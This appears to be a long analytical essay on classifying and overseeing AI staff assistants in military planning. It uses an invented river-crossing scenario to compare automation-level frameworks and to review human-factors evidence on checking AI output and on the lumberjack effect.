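Suppose the reports suggest a 70 per cent chance that the enemy will cross at the north bridge and a 30 per cent chance that it will cross at the southern ford. The brigade would lose 10 units from an undefended crossing in the north and 40 from one in the south, which is close to its artillery and supplies. The anti-tank company can stop a crossing at either place but can't cover both. The expected loss is 0.3 × 40 = 12 with the company in the north and 0.7 × 10 = 7 with it in the south, so the company should go south even though the enemy will probably cross in the north.

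In general, the company should defend the south whenever p_south × L_south is greater than p_north × L_north, where p is the probability of a crossing at that site and L is the loss it would cause. With these probabilities, that happens once the loss from a southern crossing would be more than about 2.3 times the loss from a northern one. If the losses would be equal, the company should defend the likelier site, so the forecast and the recommendation match. An officer who reads the forecast as the answer to "what should we do" has therefore assumed equal losses, probably without noticing.

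A sentence logged as analysis can thus function as decision selection in the officer's thinking. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* argues that generative AI influences decisions in this way while people are still forming them, by making some options more salient and by framing the trade-offs. It also claims that this influence differs in kind from that of books or experts, because the system adapts its suggestions in conversation. That contrast seems overstated for a staff, since an intelligence officer also answers follow-up questions and can lead a commander towards one option. Army planners guard against this by asking for the enemy's most dangerous course of action as well as the most likely one, and a staff could ask the same of an assistant.

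### Does a staff assistant automate all four stages?

*GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, 2026), a commentary in *Ergonomics*, claims that generative AI automates all four stages simultaneously. If so, every full reply from a staff assistant would fall into all four stages, and the stages would not help to tell one assistant from another.

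The published abstract calls the fourth stage "action specification", where the 2000 paper has "action implementation". The abstract of the preprint, *GenAI as Complete Cognitive Automation for Untrained Users at Population Scale*, attributed all four stages to the 2000 paper, including the renamed one. The published abstract refers to their source only as "a foundational four-stage model". Neither abstract explains the new name.

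By the original definition, the river-crossing reply reaches three of the four stages. It specifies an action by writing down what the company should do, but the action is not implemented until somebody sends the order and the company moves. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of public templates for the automation tool n8n, makes a similar distinction. A workflow that saves a model's e-mail as a draft keeps a human in control, while one that sends the e-mail lets the system act. The study calls a workflow "low-autonomy" if the model only drafts, summarises or transforms text. A staff assistant that writes orders but cannot send them is low-autonomy in this sense, although Pak and colleagues would presumably say it reaches all four stages.

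The claim that an assistant without tools performs the fourth stage therefore depends almost entirely on the change of name. The change is still defensible for much office work. Someone who asks for a summary has the finished product when it appears, and Pak and colleagues describe generative AI as delivering complete outputs for cognitive tasks. An officer whose job is to write the order likewise has the finished product once it is written. As with the rating of Voyager on the Sheridan-Verplank scale, the rater has to name the function first, because the claim holds if the function is writing the order but not if it is moving the company.

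Specification could also count as the last part of decision selection. The recommendation in the example names a unit and a place. The draft order adds a time, and a full order would add a route, firing positions and control measures. Each addition is a choice with its own drawbacks, and the officer may not have asked for any of them. On this reading, a longer draft means more automated decisions, even though the assistant has not carried out anything.

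The claim also needs qualifying at the acquisition stage, because a language model without retrieval acquires no information about last night. If the officer pastes in the reports, the officer has done the acquisition, and 28 reports are missing because a person left them out.

Automating all four stages would not be new in any case. Parasuraman and colleagues expected that one system might automate all four, each at its own level. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) give the example of self-driving cars, which take in their surroundings, analyse them, decide how to drive and physically drive. Counting the stages also leaves out how far each one is automated, so it does not distinguish the river-crossing reply from a self-driving car. The reply filters at acquisition and does nearly all of the analysis, but unlike the car, it only recommends at decision selection and does nothing at implementation.

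It does seem unusual that the user gets all of this in one piece of prose and controls it with one question. A Patriot crew can change who decides to fire without changing the classification, but an officer who adds a clause to a prompt may change the search results, the analysis and the recommendation together.

### Agreement, stability and the two displays

Raters would probably agree on most of the seven sentences. Suppose one rater follows the middle column of the table, while a second puts the reworded report under analysis and both the likely crossing and the draft order under decision selection. They agree on 4 of the 7 sentences, so observed agreement, p_o, is 0.57. Chance agreement, p_e, is (2 × 1 + 3 × 3 + 1 × 3 + 1 × 0) / 49, or 0.29, and kappa is 0.40. If they both always treat a forecast as analysis, and a draft as a decision until somebody sends it, they agree on 6 sentences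 and kappa rises to 0.77.

The seven sentences are invented, so they aren't evidence about real raters, but they do show where sorting is difficult. The rule about forecasts also has a drawback. It makes the raters agree by ignoring how the officer will use the sentence, even though that use turned a forecast into a recommendation.

The four-stage model gives a more stable classification than the Sheridan-Verplank scale. The officer's question still determines how much analysis and decision selection a reply contains, but a plain list of reports now has a class, information acquisition. The software determines whether the screen shows every report or only a selection, whatever the officer types. An army could therefore require an assistant that always displays all incoming reports and highlights those that went to the language model, and a supplier could promise to deliver it.

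That requirement also distinguishes the two river-crossing displays. The display that maps all 40 reports and marks 12 of them uses highlighting, and the one that shows only the 5 cited reports uses filtering. The 2000 paper drew this distinction for radar screens, and it applies unchanged to text. The distinction may be the most useful part of the model for a staff choosing between assistants.

### Whether finer taxonomies would help

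*The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework* (Ruscio, Metge and colleagues, 2024) divides each of the four stages into six levels, from no support to full automation. Ruscio, Metge and colleagues, who work at Airbus Defence and Space, wanted levels that apply in any domain. For decision selection and action implementation, their levels resemble the Sheridan-Verplank scale. For acquisition and analysis, the upper levels differ in whether the operator can set, change or see the criteria the system uses to filter or interpret data. At level 2 the operator sets the criteria. At level 3 the system or its designers set them, but the operator can change them. At level 4 the operator can only see them, and at level 5 the operator can neither see nor change them.

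Their worked example is an arrival manager, a tool that calculates when and in what order aircraft should land. It acquires data by criteria that the controller can see and change (A3) and does the complex calculation itself (B5). It may propose that an aircraft lose two minutes, but the controller has to approve the proposal (C2) and then give the pilot the instructions by voice (D0). The four labels summarise the tool quite well, and they show that a future version could raise the last two levels without changing the first two.

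The river-crossing reply is harder to label. Its recommendation is C2, since the assistant picks one option and the officer may choose another. The draft order is D0, or D1 if drafting counts as support for execution. Raters could differ by three levels on acquisition. The officer's question steers the search, which suggests level 2, where the user sets the criteria. But the developers chose the similarity measure and the limit of 12 reports, and the officer can't see or change either, which suggests level 5.

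GALA also handles the two displays worse than the plain four-stage model does. It lists filtering and highlighting together at level 2, and from that level up, the rating depends only on the selection criteria. A map that highlights 12 of 40 reports shows the result of the selection but not its criteria, so a strict rater would give both displays level 5. GALA adds a distinction between an assistant that lets the officer change the search, for instance to include everything from the south bank, and one that doesn't. That difference matters too, but an officer who doesn't know the southern reports exist has little reason to change the search.

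Ruscio and colleagues write that existing frameworks can make levels hard to tell apart "even among experts". Their own example, probably by mistake, describes A3 as a level for information analysis, although A is their letter for acquisition. They present GALA as an initial version that they have yet to validate.

*Who Does What?* (2026) offers a taxonomy specific to language models. It arranges 17 archetypes, or typical roles that people give the models in decision-making, by how much control the human keeps. A "data processor" does an intermediate step for a human to consider, while a "judge" supplies a final decision or prediction. Because the labels describe roles rather than software, they suit a system whose work changes with the prompt. A single reply can still play several roles, as the river-crossing answer does by starting as a data processor and ending close to a judge. The paper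 warns that control may shift when designers combine archetypes. It also notes that people may defer to a system meant only to assist them, and labeling the assigned role cannot rule this out.

*Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (Kaber, 2019) summarises Kaber's proposal as a call for descriptive levels that give the designer the expected effects on performance, workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next), in normal operation and when something goes wrong. For an assistant that filters reports and recommends one plan, the description might be that officers usually open the cited reports and rarely look for others. A commander who hasn't read the table could act on that description but would get little use from the label "C2".

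Somebody would have to check whether the description is true. Kaber suggests starting from data on older systems and correcting the descriptions once the new system is in use. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the data will ever be sufficient, and quote Price, who wrote in 1985 that the human performance data needed for function allocation "do not now exist, and they probably never will". They also see no reason why more detailed levels should predict better if the underlying concepts are wrong. The number of possible profiles supports their doubt about the data. Six levels at each of four stages make 1,296 profiles, and testing each with 20 participants would take almost 26,000 people. Most of those profiles would never be built, but a staff assistant also gets a new language model periodically, and officers may rely on the new one differently.

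Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied to Kaber that simplifying the model can help, as can elaborating it. One simplification ranks systems by their degree of automation, a single order that combines stages and levels. This ranking needs far less data than 1,296 descriptions, and experiments can test whether it predicts anything. For classification, the case for more detail looks weak. The distinction between highlighting and filtering, the most helpful one at the river, was in the original model, and the most detailed of the newer schemes blurs it.

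These schemes also don't record whether the assistant pauses between stages. Suppose one assistant writes the assessment and the order without stopping, while another shows the officer the assessment and continues only when the officer has corrected or accepted it. Both filter the same reports, draw the same inferences and recommend a single plan, so they get the same four labels. But only the second lets the officer ask about the southern ford before the model writes a plan that relies on the north bridge.

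## Where an officer can check an answer that arrives whole

A pause between stages gives the officer an extra chance to check the answer. The value of that chance depends on what the officer could see at each step, so it helps to follow the two missed reports from the search to the order.

### From the missed reports to the draft order

The error starts in retrieval, which leaves out both reports of fording equipment. An officer who sees only a list of the 12 selected reports would find nothing wrong with it, so pausing here helps only if the screen also shows the other 28.

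The assessment then names the north bridge as the likely crossing. The cited reports support this, so the only clue to the error is that the assessment doesn't mention the southern ford. An officer who knows the river might notice the omission, but one who arrived yesterday probably wouldn't.

Links to the reports do little to help an officer check the search behind an answer. *HANSEL* (2026), a paper on checking the work of web agents, describes an agent that sorts results by price and filters them by location. The link in its answer may open the page without those settings, so the user has to rebuild the search to verify the answer. Similarly, an officer who opens report 7 can read it but can't see the search that found it and missed two others.

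The recommendation also lets the officer check whether the company can reach the bridge by 08:00 and whether it has enough missiles. Both answers may be yes. The draft order adds timings and unit names, and the operations officer can check them all without finding a reason to think about the south.

Some early errors become easier to see in the order. If the search had picked up reports about a river in another division's sector, the assessment might still read well, but the order would send the company to a bridge that isn't on the brigade's map, and somebody would surely notice. Other errors, such as a wrong march time, first appear when the model writes the order.

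### When separate checks pay

Suppose retrieval goes wrong in 5 per cent of answers, the assessment in 10 per cent and the recommendation in 10 per cent. Suppose also that these errors are independent, that drafting adds none, and that whoever catches an error repairs it completely. The share of answers without an error is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.7695, so about 23.1 per cent contain at least one. The 10 per cent for assessments covers only mistakes the model makes with the right reports in its prompt, so the wrong assessment at the river counts as a retrieval error because it followed from the missing reports.

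| How the officer checks | Answers that still contain an error |
|---|---|
| No check | 23.1% |
| After each stage, catching 60% of errors | 9.7% |
| Once at the end, catching 60% of faulty answers | 9.2% |
| Once at the end, catching 30% of faulty answers | 16.1% |

Checks after each stage cut the three error rates to 2, 4 and 4 per cent, which leaves 9.7 per cent of answers faulty (1 − 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.96). One equally good check at the end leaves 9.2 per cent (0.4 × 23.1). The single check does slightly better because about 2 per cent of answers contain more than one error, and the calculation assumes that an officer who finds a faulty answer repairs everything in it. If the officer had to catch each error separately, both methods would leave the same percentage of answers faulty.

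Separating the stages therefore helps only if errors are harder to see at the end. With these numbers, three checks do better only when a single check at the end would catch less than about 58 per cent of faulty answers. Three checks also take more of the officer's attention. If the officer hurries and catches only 40 per cent of errors at each check, 14.3 per cent of answers still contain an error, which is clearly worse than with one careful check at the end.

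A final check may be worse than separate checks only at catching retrieval errors. Suppose it still catches 60 per cent of errors in assessments and recommendations, each separately, but only 10 per cent of retrieval errors. Then 12.0 per cent of answers still contain an error, compared with 9.7 per cent under separate checks. But if the separate check on retrieval shows the officer only the 12 selected reports, and so catches nothing, 12.4 per cent of answers under separate checks contain an error, and the officer gains nothing from the extra stop.

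### Evidence on late checks

Checking along the way saves time when something goes wrong early. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. In half of the comparison trials, the agent asked for confirmation only at the end. In the other half, it also stopped at points along the way. A mathematical model had chosen these points by weighing the time a check takes against the time needed to find the first wrong step and redo everything after it. These stops cut average task time by 13.5 per cent. The saving was about 29 per cent for early errors and 2 per cent for errors in the middle, but tasks with late errors took 4.5 per cent longer.

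This pattern fits the idea that early errors take the most work to fix, but the study measured time, not the share of errors that people caught. Waiting for the agent took up about 78 per cent of the time, and part of the saving came from having less work to redo. A language model can rewrite an assessment in seconds, so a staff would save less time. More relevant is that each confirmation took 38 per cent less time when people checked along the way, because they only had to think about the most recent steps. One participant who had to check at the end felt confused about which step to look at.

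The mathematical model also treats every earlier step as correct once the user has confirmed the current one. That is reasonable for a shopping cart, because the user can see its contents. But in the river case, an officer who approved the assessment would also be approving the retrieval, without having seen the 28 reports.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring how often people catch errors. It reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the last study, participants judged finished answers, half of which were wrong. One interface showed a log of the agent's steps. The other added a checklist of requirements and a list of the assumptions the agent had made. Participants found errors faster with the second interface, but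 their overall accuracy was similar, at 77 per cent against 73. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54 per cent) with each interface.

A final check at that rate would leave an error in 10.6 per cent of the river answers, only about one point more than three checks that each catch 60 per cent. So these results don't show that checking at the end is hopeless. They probably overstate how well it works, though, since the participants had about five minutes for each answer, could look things up in a browser, and had nothing else to do. People who wrongly accepted an answer were also more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 with the plain log.

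None of this separates early errors from late ones. The closest example to a missed report is a task in which Magentic-UI had to find every tuna appetizer on a recipe site. Five of ten attempts failed, mostly because the agent never scrolled down to the section that listed appetizers. In the study of finished answers, every participant thought the agent had not been thorough enough on at least one task, but they had no good way to find out. One participant, who was trusting the agent to have searched completely, said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong." Similarly, an officer can confirm that five citations are accurate but has no good way to tell whether the agent missed a report.

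Showing the stages can even give people false confidence. In another of these studies, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. Participants recognised 39 per cent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the process, and 65 per cent with a list of requirements and assumptions. Some of the gap may be due to the tasks, which differed between the two displays. Still, a neat sequence such as "12 reports found, assessment complete, plan ready" could easily give a tired officer the same false confidence.

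The case for a separate check is therefore strongest at retrieval, where the officer can no longer see the evidence of an error. The case is much less clear for assessments and recommendations. An officer with ten minutes to spare would probably do better to spend most of them on the reports the assistant didn't use.

### From writing the plan to judging it

A planner who receives a finished assessment has to judge it without the incidental knowledge they would have gained by reading the 40 reports behind it. In *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024), Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues argue that generative AI moves its users from producing work to evaluating it, and that evaluating is often harder than it looks. Their title refers to the "ironies of automation", a 1983 phrase for the observation that the more advanced an automated system is, the more important its human operator may be.

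Much of their evidence comes from programmers. In one experiment they review, people who used the coding assistant GitHub Copilot failed to finish their tasks more often than people who used ordinary autocomplete, and those who finished were no faster. Some said they couldn't guess where a bug might be because they hadn't written the code. Students who used AI in law exams were more likely to miss hidden issues, which is similar to what happens at the river.

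Simkute and colleagues connect this to older cases in which automation removed information that nobody had recognized as such. When paper mills moved their operators into control rooms, the operators could no longer smell and hear the machinery, and lost clues that might have helped them diagnose a fault. The line about snorkel kits is a similar clue. It answers no question the officer had thought to ask, and a planner would find it only by reading through the pile.

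The user studies date from 2023 and earlier, and coding assistants have improved so much since then that the failure rates are of little use now. But the argument about lost knowledge doesn't depend on those rates. A better assistant gives the planner less reason to read the reports, so the planner may know even less when the assistant is wrong.

Commanders have always judged plans they didn't write, but they could question a planner who had read the reports. If the planner has also only judged a language model's finished answer, the commander may have nobody to question who has read the reports.

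Simkute and colleagues propose five remedies.

- **Continuous feedback.** The system shows which parts of its input it is using and how they affect the output. At the river, this would include a list of the reports that went to the model.
- **Personalisation.** Users decide when the system helps and how. Copywriters produced better work when the AI commented on their drafts than when it wrote most of the text, so a planner might write the assessment and ask the assistant to criticise it.
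- **Ecological interface design.** The screen shows the important relationships in the work itself. For a river crossing, that could be a map with every possible site and the reports that concern it, which would make an empty southern bank look odd.
- **Better timing of interruptions.** The system interrupts at natural breaks between tasks, such as the one between assessing the enemy and planning a response.
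- **Clear task allocation.** The user always knows which tasks the system is doing.

These proposals come from research on older automation, and the paper does not test them on language models. Feedback and the map deal most directly with the missing reports. Clear allocation seems the weakest of the five here. Even if a brigade stated in writing that the assistant finds the reports and the officer approves the plan, and everybody understood this, the company would still go to the wrong end of the river.

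### What the officer and the assistant need from each other

Coactive design starts from this weakness in allocation. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, developed it for people who work with robots. They argue that splitting a job into tasks and giving each one to a person or a machine leaves out coordination, the difficult part of working together. Their objection also applies to levels of automation, because a designer can learn from a level what the machine could take over, but not what the person and the machine will then need from each other. For example, a designer who knows that the assistant is at level 4 can't tell that the officer needs to see the 28 unused reports.

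In coactive design, interdependence means the relationships that people and machines use to manage their dependencies in a shared activity. Some dependencies are required because one side lacks something it needs. An assistant cannot properly weigh one crossing against another until somebody tells it what losses the commander would accept. Others are opportunistic, because each side could manage alone but they do better together. An officer could find the southern ford on the map unaided, but it would still be useful for the assistant to note that its reports don't mention the ford.

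Designers support these relationships by providing three things:

- **Observability** means that each side makes the relevant parts of its status, and of what it knows about the task and the surroundings, visible to the other.
- **Predictability** means that each side acts regularly enough for the other to rely on it when planning its own actions.
- **Directability** means that each side can influence what the other does, whether by a command, a suggestion or a warning.

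All three apply in both directions, so the assistant also needs some way to receive what the officer knows, such as the location of a ford that no report mentions. Johnson and colleagues want enough of each, not as much as possible, because too much information can be as harmful as too little. Many Magentic-UI users would probably agree, since they found its full record of steps long and repetitive.

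To work out what is enough, a designer fills in an interdependence analysis table, listing the parts of the task and rating how well one party could perform each part and how another could support it. The designer rates the performer green if it can do the part alone, yellow if it is not fully reliable, orange if it has some ability but not enough, and red if it has none. The supporting party is green if its help would make the work more efficient, yellow if its help would make the work more reliable, orange if the work requires its help, and red if it cannot help.

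The table below applies the method to the invented river example, with the assistant as performer and the officer in support. The ratings are judgements about that example.

| Step | Assistant as performer | Officer in support | What the officer must see | What the officer must be able to predict | What the officer must be able to redirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find reports | Yellow: the search can miss relevant reports | Yellow: knows which places and equipment matter | All 40 reports, with the 12 marked | Which kinds of report the search tends to miss | The selection, before the model reads it |
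| Assess | Yellow: can misread or overlook evidence | Yellow: knows the ground | Reports for and against each crossing, including uncited ones | When a forecast is likely to be weak | The list of crossings, by adding the southern ford |
| Recommend | Orange: lacks the losses the commander would accept | Orange: has to supply them | The losses that the advice assumes | How the advice would change if the south became likelier | Those losses, or the site to defend |
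| Draft the order | Yellow: can invent names and miscalculate times | Yellow: can check against the map | Details that the model added | Which details it tends to get wrong | One detail, without a rewrite of the rest |

A full analysis would add columns for other ways of sharing the work. For example, an officer could find the reports by skimming all 40 while the assistant marked those that mention the river. At a minute each, the skimming might take 40 minutes. In this arrangement, the assistant's support would be coded green for efficiency, and the officer would read the line about snorkel kits.

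The table's first row distinguishes the two displays at the river. The table also distinguishes an assistant that pauses from one that doesn't, because an officer can't redirect a selection that the model has already used. The Sheridan-Verplank scale makes neither distinction. However, the table is a method for finding requirements, and it doesn't give a class that two raters could agree on. It also doesn't predict how often officers will look at the unmarked reports when they can. Finally, it relies on the designer's imagination, since a designer who has never thought about missing reports will probably rate the search green.

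Coactive design's practical record is in robotics. According to *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), the team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, where Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich worked, used coactive design for its operator interface in the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, and the method still guides interface design for humanoid robots. Those interfaces are for expert operators, who can see when a robot misses a door handle. The method may be just as useful for staff assistants, but success with robots is weak evidence for it, because an officer sees no sign when a search misses a report.

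### Asking a follow-up question

An officer might say that a staff assistant is already as directable as anyone could want, because the officer can ask it another question. Asking "What about the southern ford?" would probably prompt a new search that finds both reports of fording equipment and leads to a different assessment, and no designer had to foresee that question. Older automation lacked this flexibility. A pilot can't ask an autothrottle what it would do if the wind changed.

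This is a good reply, but the officer needs some reason to ask about the ford. As Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out, users have to find and define a problem before they can steer the system away from it. Zhou and colleagues interviewed eight people who had supervised commercial agents. Six said that even though they could take control at any moment, they were uncertain about when to check. This was partly because the agents worked for many minutes. An officer reads an answer in one sitting, but still has to work out which of its sentences to doubt.

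A general question needs less foresight, and Captain Ebell's lesson from the staff college, never to accept the first answer, is reason enough to ask one. But if the officer asks "What did you leave out?" and the software doesn't search again, the model has only the 12 reports and its earlier reply to work from. It may describe the 7 reports it didn't cite sensibly but not mention the other 28. "Search again for anything that suggests a different crossing" is better because it gives the retrieval software new words to match and doesn't require the officer to have thought of snorkels.

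It is hard to tell from these studies how much such questions improve on a single reading. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues removed the chat function for their test of finished answers, and three participants said they would have liked to ask the agent to justify itself. Questions might have raised the 54 per cent, but they might also have produced more persuasive explanations of wrong answers, since a model's account of its reasoning need not match how it reached the answer.

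Conversation is also a clumsy way to correct one step. Suppose the officer asks about the ford and the assistant replies with an accurate paragraph on the fording equipment. The draft order further up the screen still sends the company to the north bridge, and an officer in a hurry may copy it. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a chat system that regenerated the later steps when a user corrected an earlier one. The study's 80 participants worked on mathematical word problems, checking the AI's responses, correcting them where necessary, and checking the new version before going on. In a staff assistant built this way, an officer who added the ford to the assessment would get a new recommendation and a new order in place of the old ones.

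## The evidence that more automation helps until it fails

An assistant that rewrites the whole plan after every correction saves the officer work, but it also takes over more of the planning. Human-factors researchers have long warned that the more of a task automation does, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

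In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues give the example of a system that helps surgeons navigate during an operation. As long as the system is reliable, surgeons using a more automated version should work faster, more accurately and with less effort. If it breaks down or makes an error, they should do worse than surgeons using a less automated version.

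The usual explanation is that people with less to do turn to other tasks and lose situation awareness. At the river, an officer who receives a finished plan at 06:00 can spend the next half hour on a fuel request, which is a benefit. But if the network goes down at 07:00 and the commander wants a new plan, nobody in the command post will have read the overnight reports.

### Ranking systems by degree of automation

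To test the effect, researchers have to be able to say which of two systems has more automation. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many experiments, and ranked the systems in it by their degree of automation. They relied on three postulates, which apply when everything else is equal:

- **A higher level is more automation.** An assistant that recommends one plan has more than an assistant that offers three.
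- **A later stage is more automation.** An assistant that recommends a plan has more than one that only assesses the enemy.
- **Higher levels at more stages are more automation.** An agent that searches, assesses, recommends and sends the order has more than a program that only sorts the reports.

These postulates don't settle every comparison. If one system automates an early stage at a high level and another automates a later stage at a lower level, Onnasch and colleagues consider it impossible to say which has more automation. None of the experiments in their meta-analysis made such a comparison, but an army choosing software could easily face one.

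Suppose a brigade has a text-only staff assistant and a simple resupply tool. The tool reads the fuel reports and requests more fuel when the total falls below a figure an officer has set. The table compares both with a version of the assistant that can send orders itself.

| Stage | Text-only assistant | Resupply tool | Assistant that sends orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | High | Low | High |
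| Information analysis | High | Low | High |
| Decision selection | Low | Low | Low |
| Action implementation | None | High | High |

The assistant that sends orders has at least as much automation as the text-only assistant at every stage, and more at one, so it ranks higher. It also ranks above the resupply tool. The text-only assistant and the resupply tool can't be ranked against each other, because the assistant does more of the searching and analysis but only the tool acts.

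Adding up scores doesn't settle which system is more automated, because the result depends on the weights. If none counts as 0, low as 1 and high as 2, both systems score 5. If high counts as 3, the assistant scores 7 and the tool 6. If high counts as 2 but the last stage counts double, the tool scores 7 and the assistant 5. Onnasch and colleagues doubted that anyone could measure stages and levels precisely enough to justify a set of weights. The lumberjack effect therefore doesn't predict which system would leave an officer worse off after a failure.

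It does predict how officers will perform with the two river-crossing displays. Filtering reports is a higher level of acquisition automation than highlighting them, so the display that shows only the 5 cited reports is more automated than the map that shows all 40. Officers should work faster with the short list on an ordinary night, but do worse with it when the search has missed something.

### What the meta-analysis found

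Onnasch and colleagues found 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. They separated performance while the automation worked from return-to-manual performance, which is how well people do the task unaided after the automation stops. They also collected results on workload and situation awareness.

The experiments measured very different outcomes, from the time taken to find a fault to the accuracy of a decision, and few reported effect sizes, so the researchers converted the results to ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with fully manual work at 0, and then by each outcome. Two conditions tied on an outcome unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

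They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1, when the rankings are exactly opposite, to +1, when they match. In the version that allows for ties,

τ = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂)),

where N is the number of pairs of conditions, C the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, D the number they put in opposite orders, and T₁ and T₂ the pairs tied in each ranking. Take an experiment with three degrees of automation in which people did significantly better with the highest, while the other two did not differ. There are three pairs. Two are in the same order, none is in the opposite order, and one is tied on performance, so tau is 2/√(3 × 2), or .82.

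The overall figures are simple averages across the experiments that measured each outcome.

| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average tau | Published p-value (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 | .0005 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Workload | 12 | −.242 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |

All four results are in the direction expected from the lumberjack effect. Of the 16 experiments on routine performance, twelve had a positive correlation and one had a negative correlation. Of the nine that included a return to manual control, five had a clearly negative correlation. In eight of those nine, the correlation was more favourable for routine performance than for performance during failure, and in the ninth both were zero.

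The evidence for the benefit is much firmer than the evidence for the harm. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect, and researchers usually want it below .05. These p-values are one-tailed and count only results in the predicted direction. On two-tailed tests, which count results in both directions, only the p-value for routine performance would fall below .05, and the one for return to manual would be about .06.

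The workload result is not statistically significant even as published, and the published test statistic (t = −1.284 from 12 experiments) gives a one-tailed p of about .11, twice the printed value. Workload fell with more automation in six experiments but rose strongly in two. Situation awareness fell in five experiments, showed no effect in four and rose in two.

Using ranks also discards the size of each effect. An aid that makes people 2 per cent faster counts as much as one that makes them 50 per cent faster, if both differences are statistically significant. Small experiments often miss real effects, and each miss enters the average as a zero. So the meta-analysis can support the claim that more automation tends to make failures worse, but a commander can't use it to estimate how much worse.

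### The boundary between analysis and action selection

Onnasch and colleagues then looked for a point at which the harm increases. They selected six experiments in which the automation went from helping people assess a situation to helping them choose an action. In these six, the correlation with routine performance rose to .68, and the correlation with return-to-manual performance fell to −.90, compared with −.34 overall.

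They attribute the drop to operators no longer choosing actions for themselves. In memory experiments, people remember material better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it. Similarly, an operator who works out an action has to use the available information, and so knows more about the situation when the automation stops. If this is right, an officer who asks the assistant "Where will they cross?" and then works out the response would be better prepared to continue without it than one who also asks it what to do.

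A set of NASA slides presents the lumberjack effect in a way that fits this boundary, reducing the four stages to two: situation assessment ("what's going on") and decision and action ("what do we do?").

Judging by the values published for each experiment, the figure of −.90 rests on only two of the six, because only those two included a return-to-manual test. Their correlations were −.82 and −1. Manzey and Onnasch co-authored both, and the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data. Two experiments by the same group are a good reason to test the boundary again, but they don't establish it for other kinds of work.

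The meta-analysis also found no level of automation below which people benefit without any drawback. Onnasch and colleagues advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a return to manual control would be a serious problem, whereas some earlier researchers had recommended medium levels of automation as the best compromise.

### When the advice is wrong

In at least three of the six experiments, the automation kept running but some of its output was wrong, which is closer to how a staff assistant usually fails. Two of those used military tasks.

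In *Status or recommendation* (1990), Crocoll and Coury asked participants to identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them, as an air-defence crew does. Some participants had an aid that gave an aircraft's status, such as friendly or hostile, some had an aid that recommended whether to engage, and some received both. All the aids helped when they were accurate, but when they were wrong, performance suffered least among people who had received only the status, because they still had to make the decision themselves.

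Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) used a task that resembles a staff's targeting work. Eighteen participants had to pick out the most dangerous enemy unit and match it with the friendly unit best placed to attack it. One aid only supplied information for the comparison. Three others supported the decision itself and differed in how far they narrowed the choice. The aids were right either 80 or 60 per cent of the time.

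Reliable aids of every kind made decisions faster. In the 80 per cent condition, wrong output from a decision aid reduced accuracy more than wrong output from the information aid. In the 60 per cent condition, wrong output from both kinds of aid reduced accuracy.

A plausible explanation is that people rely more on an aid that is usually right, and that a recommendation is easier to follow without thinking than a list of distances. A better language model makes fewer errors, but it may also leave officers less ready for those that remain. Suppose one assistant is wrong in 20 per cent of its answers and officers catch half of the errors, so they act on a wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. If a newer model is wrong in 8 per cent of its answers and officers catch only a quarter of the errors, they act on a wrong answer 6 per cent of the time. The model's error rate has fallen by 60 per cent,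 but the rate at which officers act on wrong answers has fallen by only 40 per cent.

Neither experiment contributes to the −.90 figure, because neither included a return to manual performance. In the meta-analysis, they count mainly as evidence that automation improves routine performance. Their findings about wrong advice, the most useful part for a staff, don't appear in the averages.

### The dispute over complex work

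Jamieson and Skraaning object that designers can learn little about complex jobs from the meta-analysis. Only four of its 18 experiments used participants who were not students. One of these recruited military personnel for a task outside their expertise, and another recruited them for a futuristic task that their experience only partly covered. The other two used air traffic controllers and airline pilots. Jamieson and Skraaning also have doubts about the ranking method.

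The published values support them on routine performance. The four experiments without students had correlations of −.82, 0, 0 and 1, which average about .05. The other 12 experiments that measured routine performance had an average correlation of about .66. On these figures, the benefit of a higher degree of automation almost disappears outside the student samples.

But these experiments provide very little evidence about failure. Only the one with air traffic controllers included a return to manual control. Its 20 controllers tended to do better without the aid than with an aid that had failed, but the difference was not significant (p = .14), so the result counts as a zero. One of the two military experiments had six participants, and the other had three per condition. With samples that small, a zero mostly shows that the researchers could have detected only a very large effect.

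Sarter and Schroeder's (2001) experiment with pilots deserves more weight than its single entry in the meta-analysis suggests. In it, 27 airline pilots flew simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine had no aid, nine had a display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a display that gave instructions for dealing with it. Both displays helped when their information was accurate. When it was wrong, pilots with either display did worse than those with no aid, and those given instructions did worst. So the difference between information and recommendations does appear among professionals, at least when the automation is wrong and still running. The meta-analysis and Jamieson and Skraaning both count this experiment only as a benefit for routine performance.

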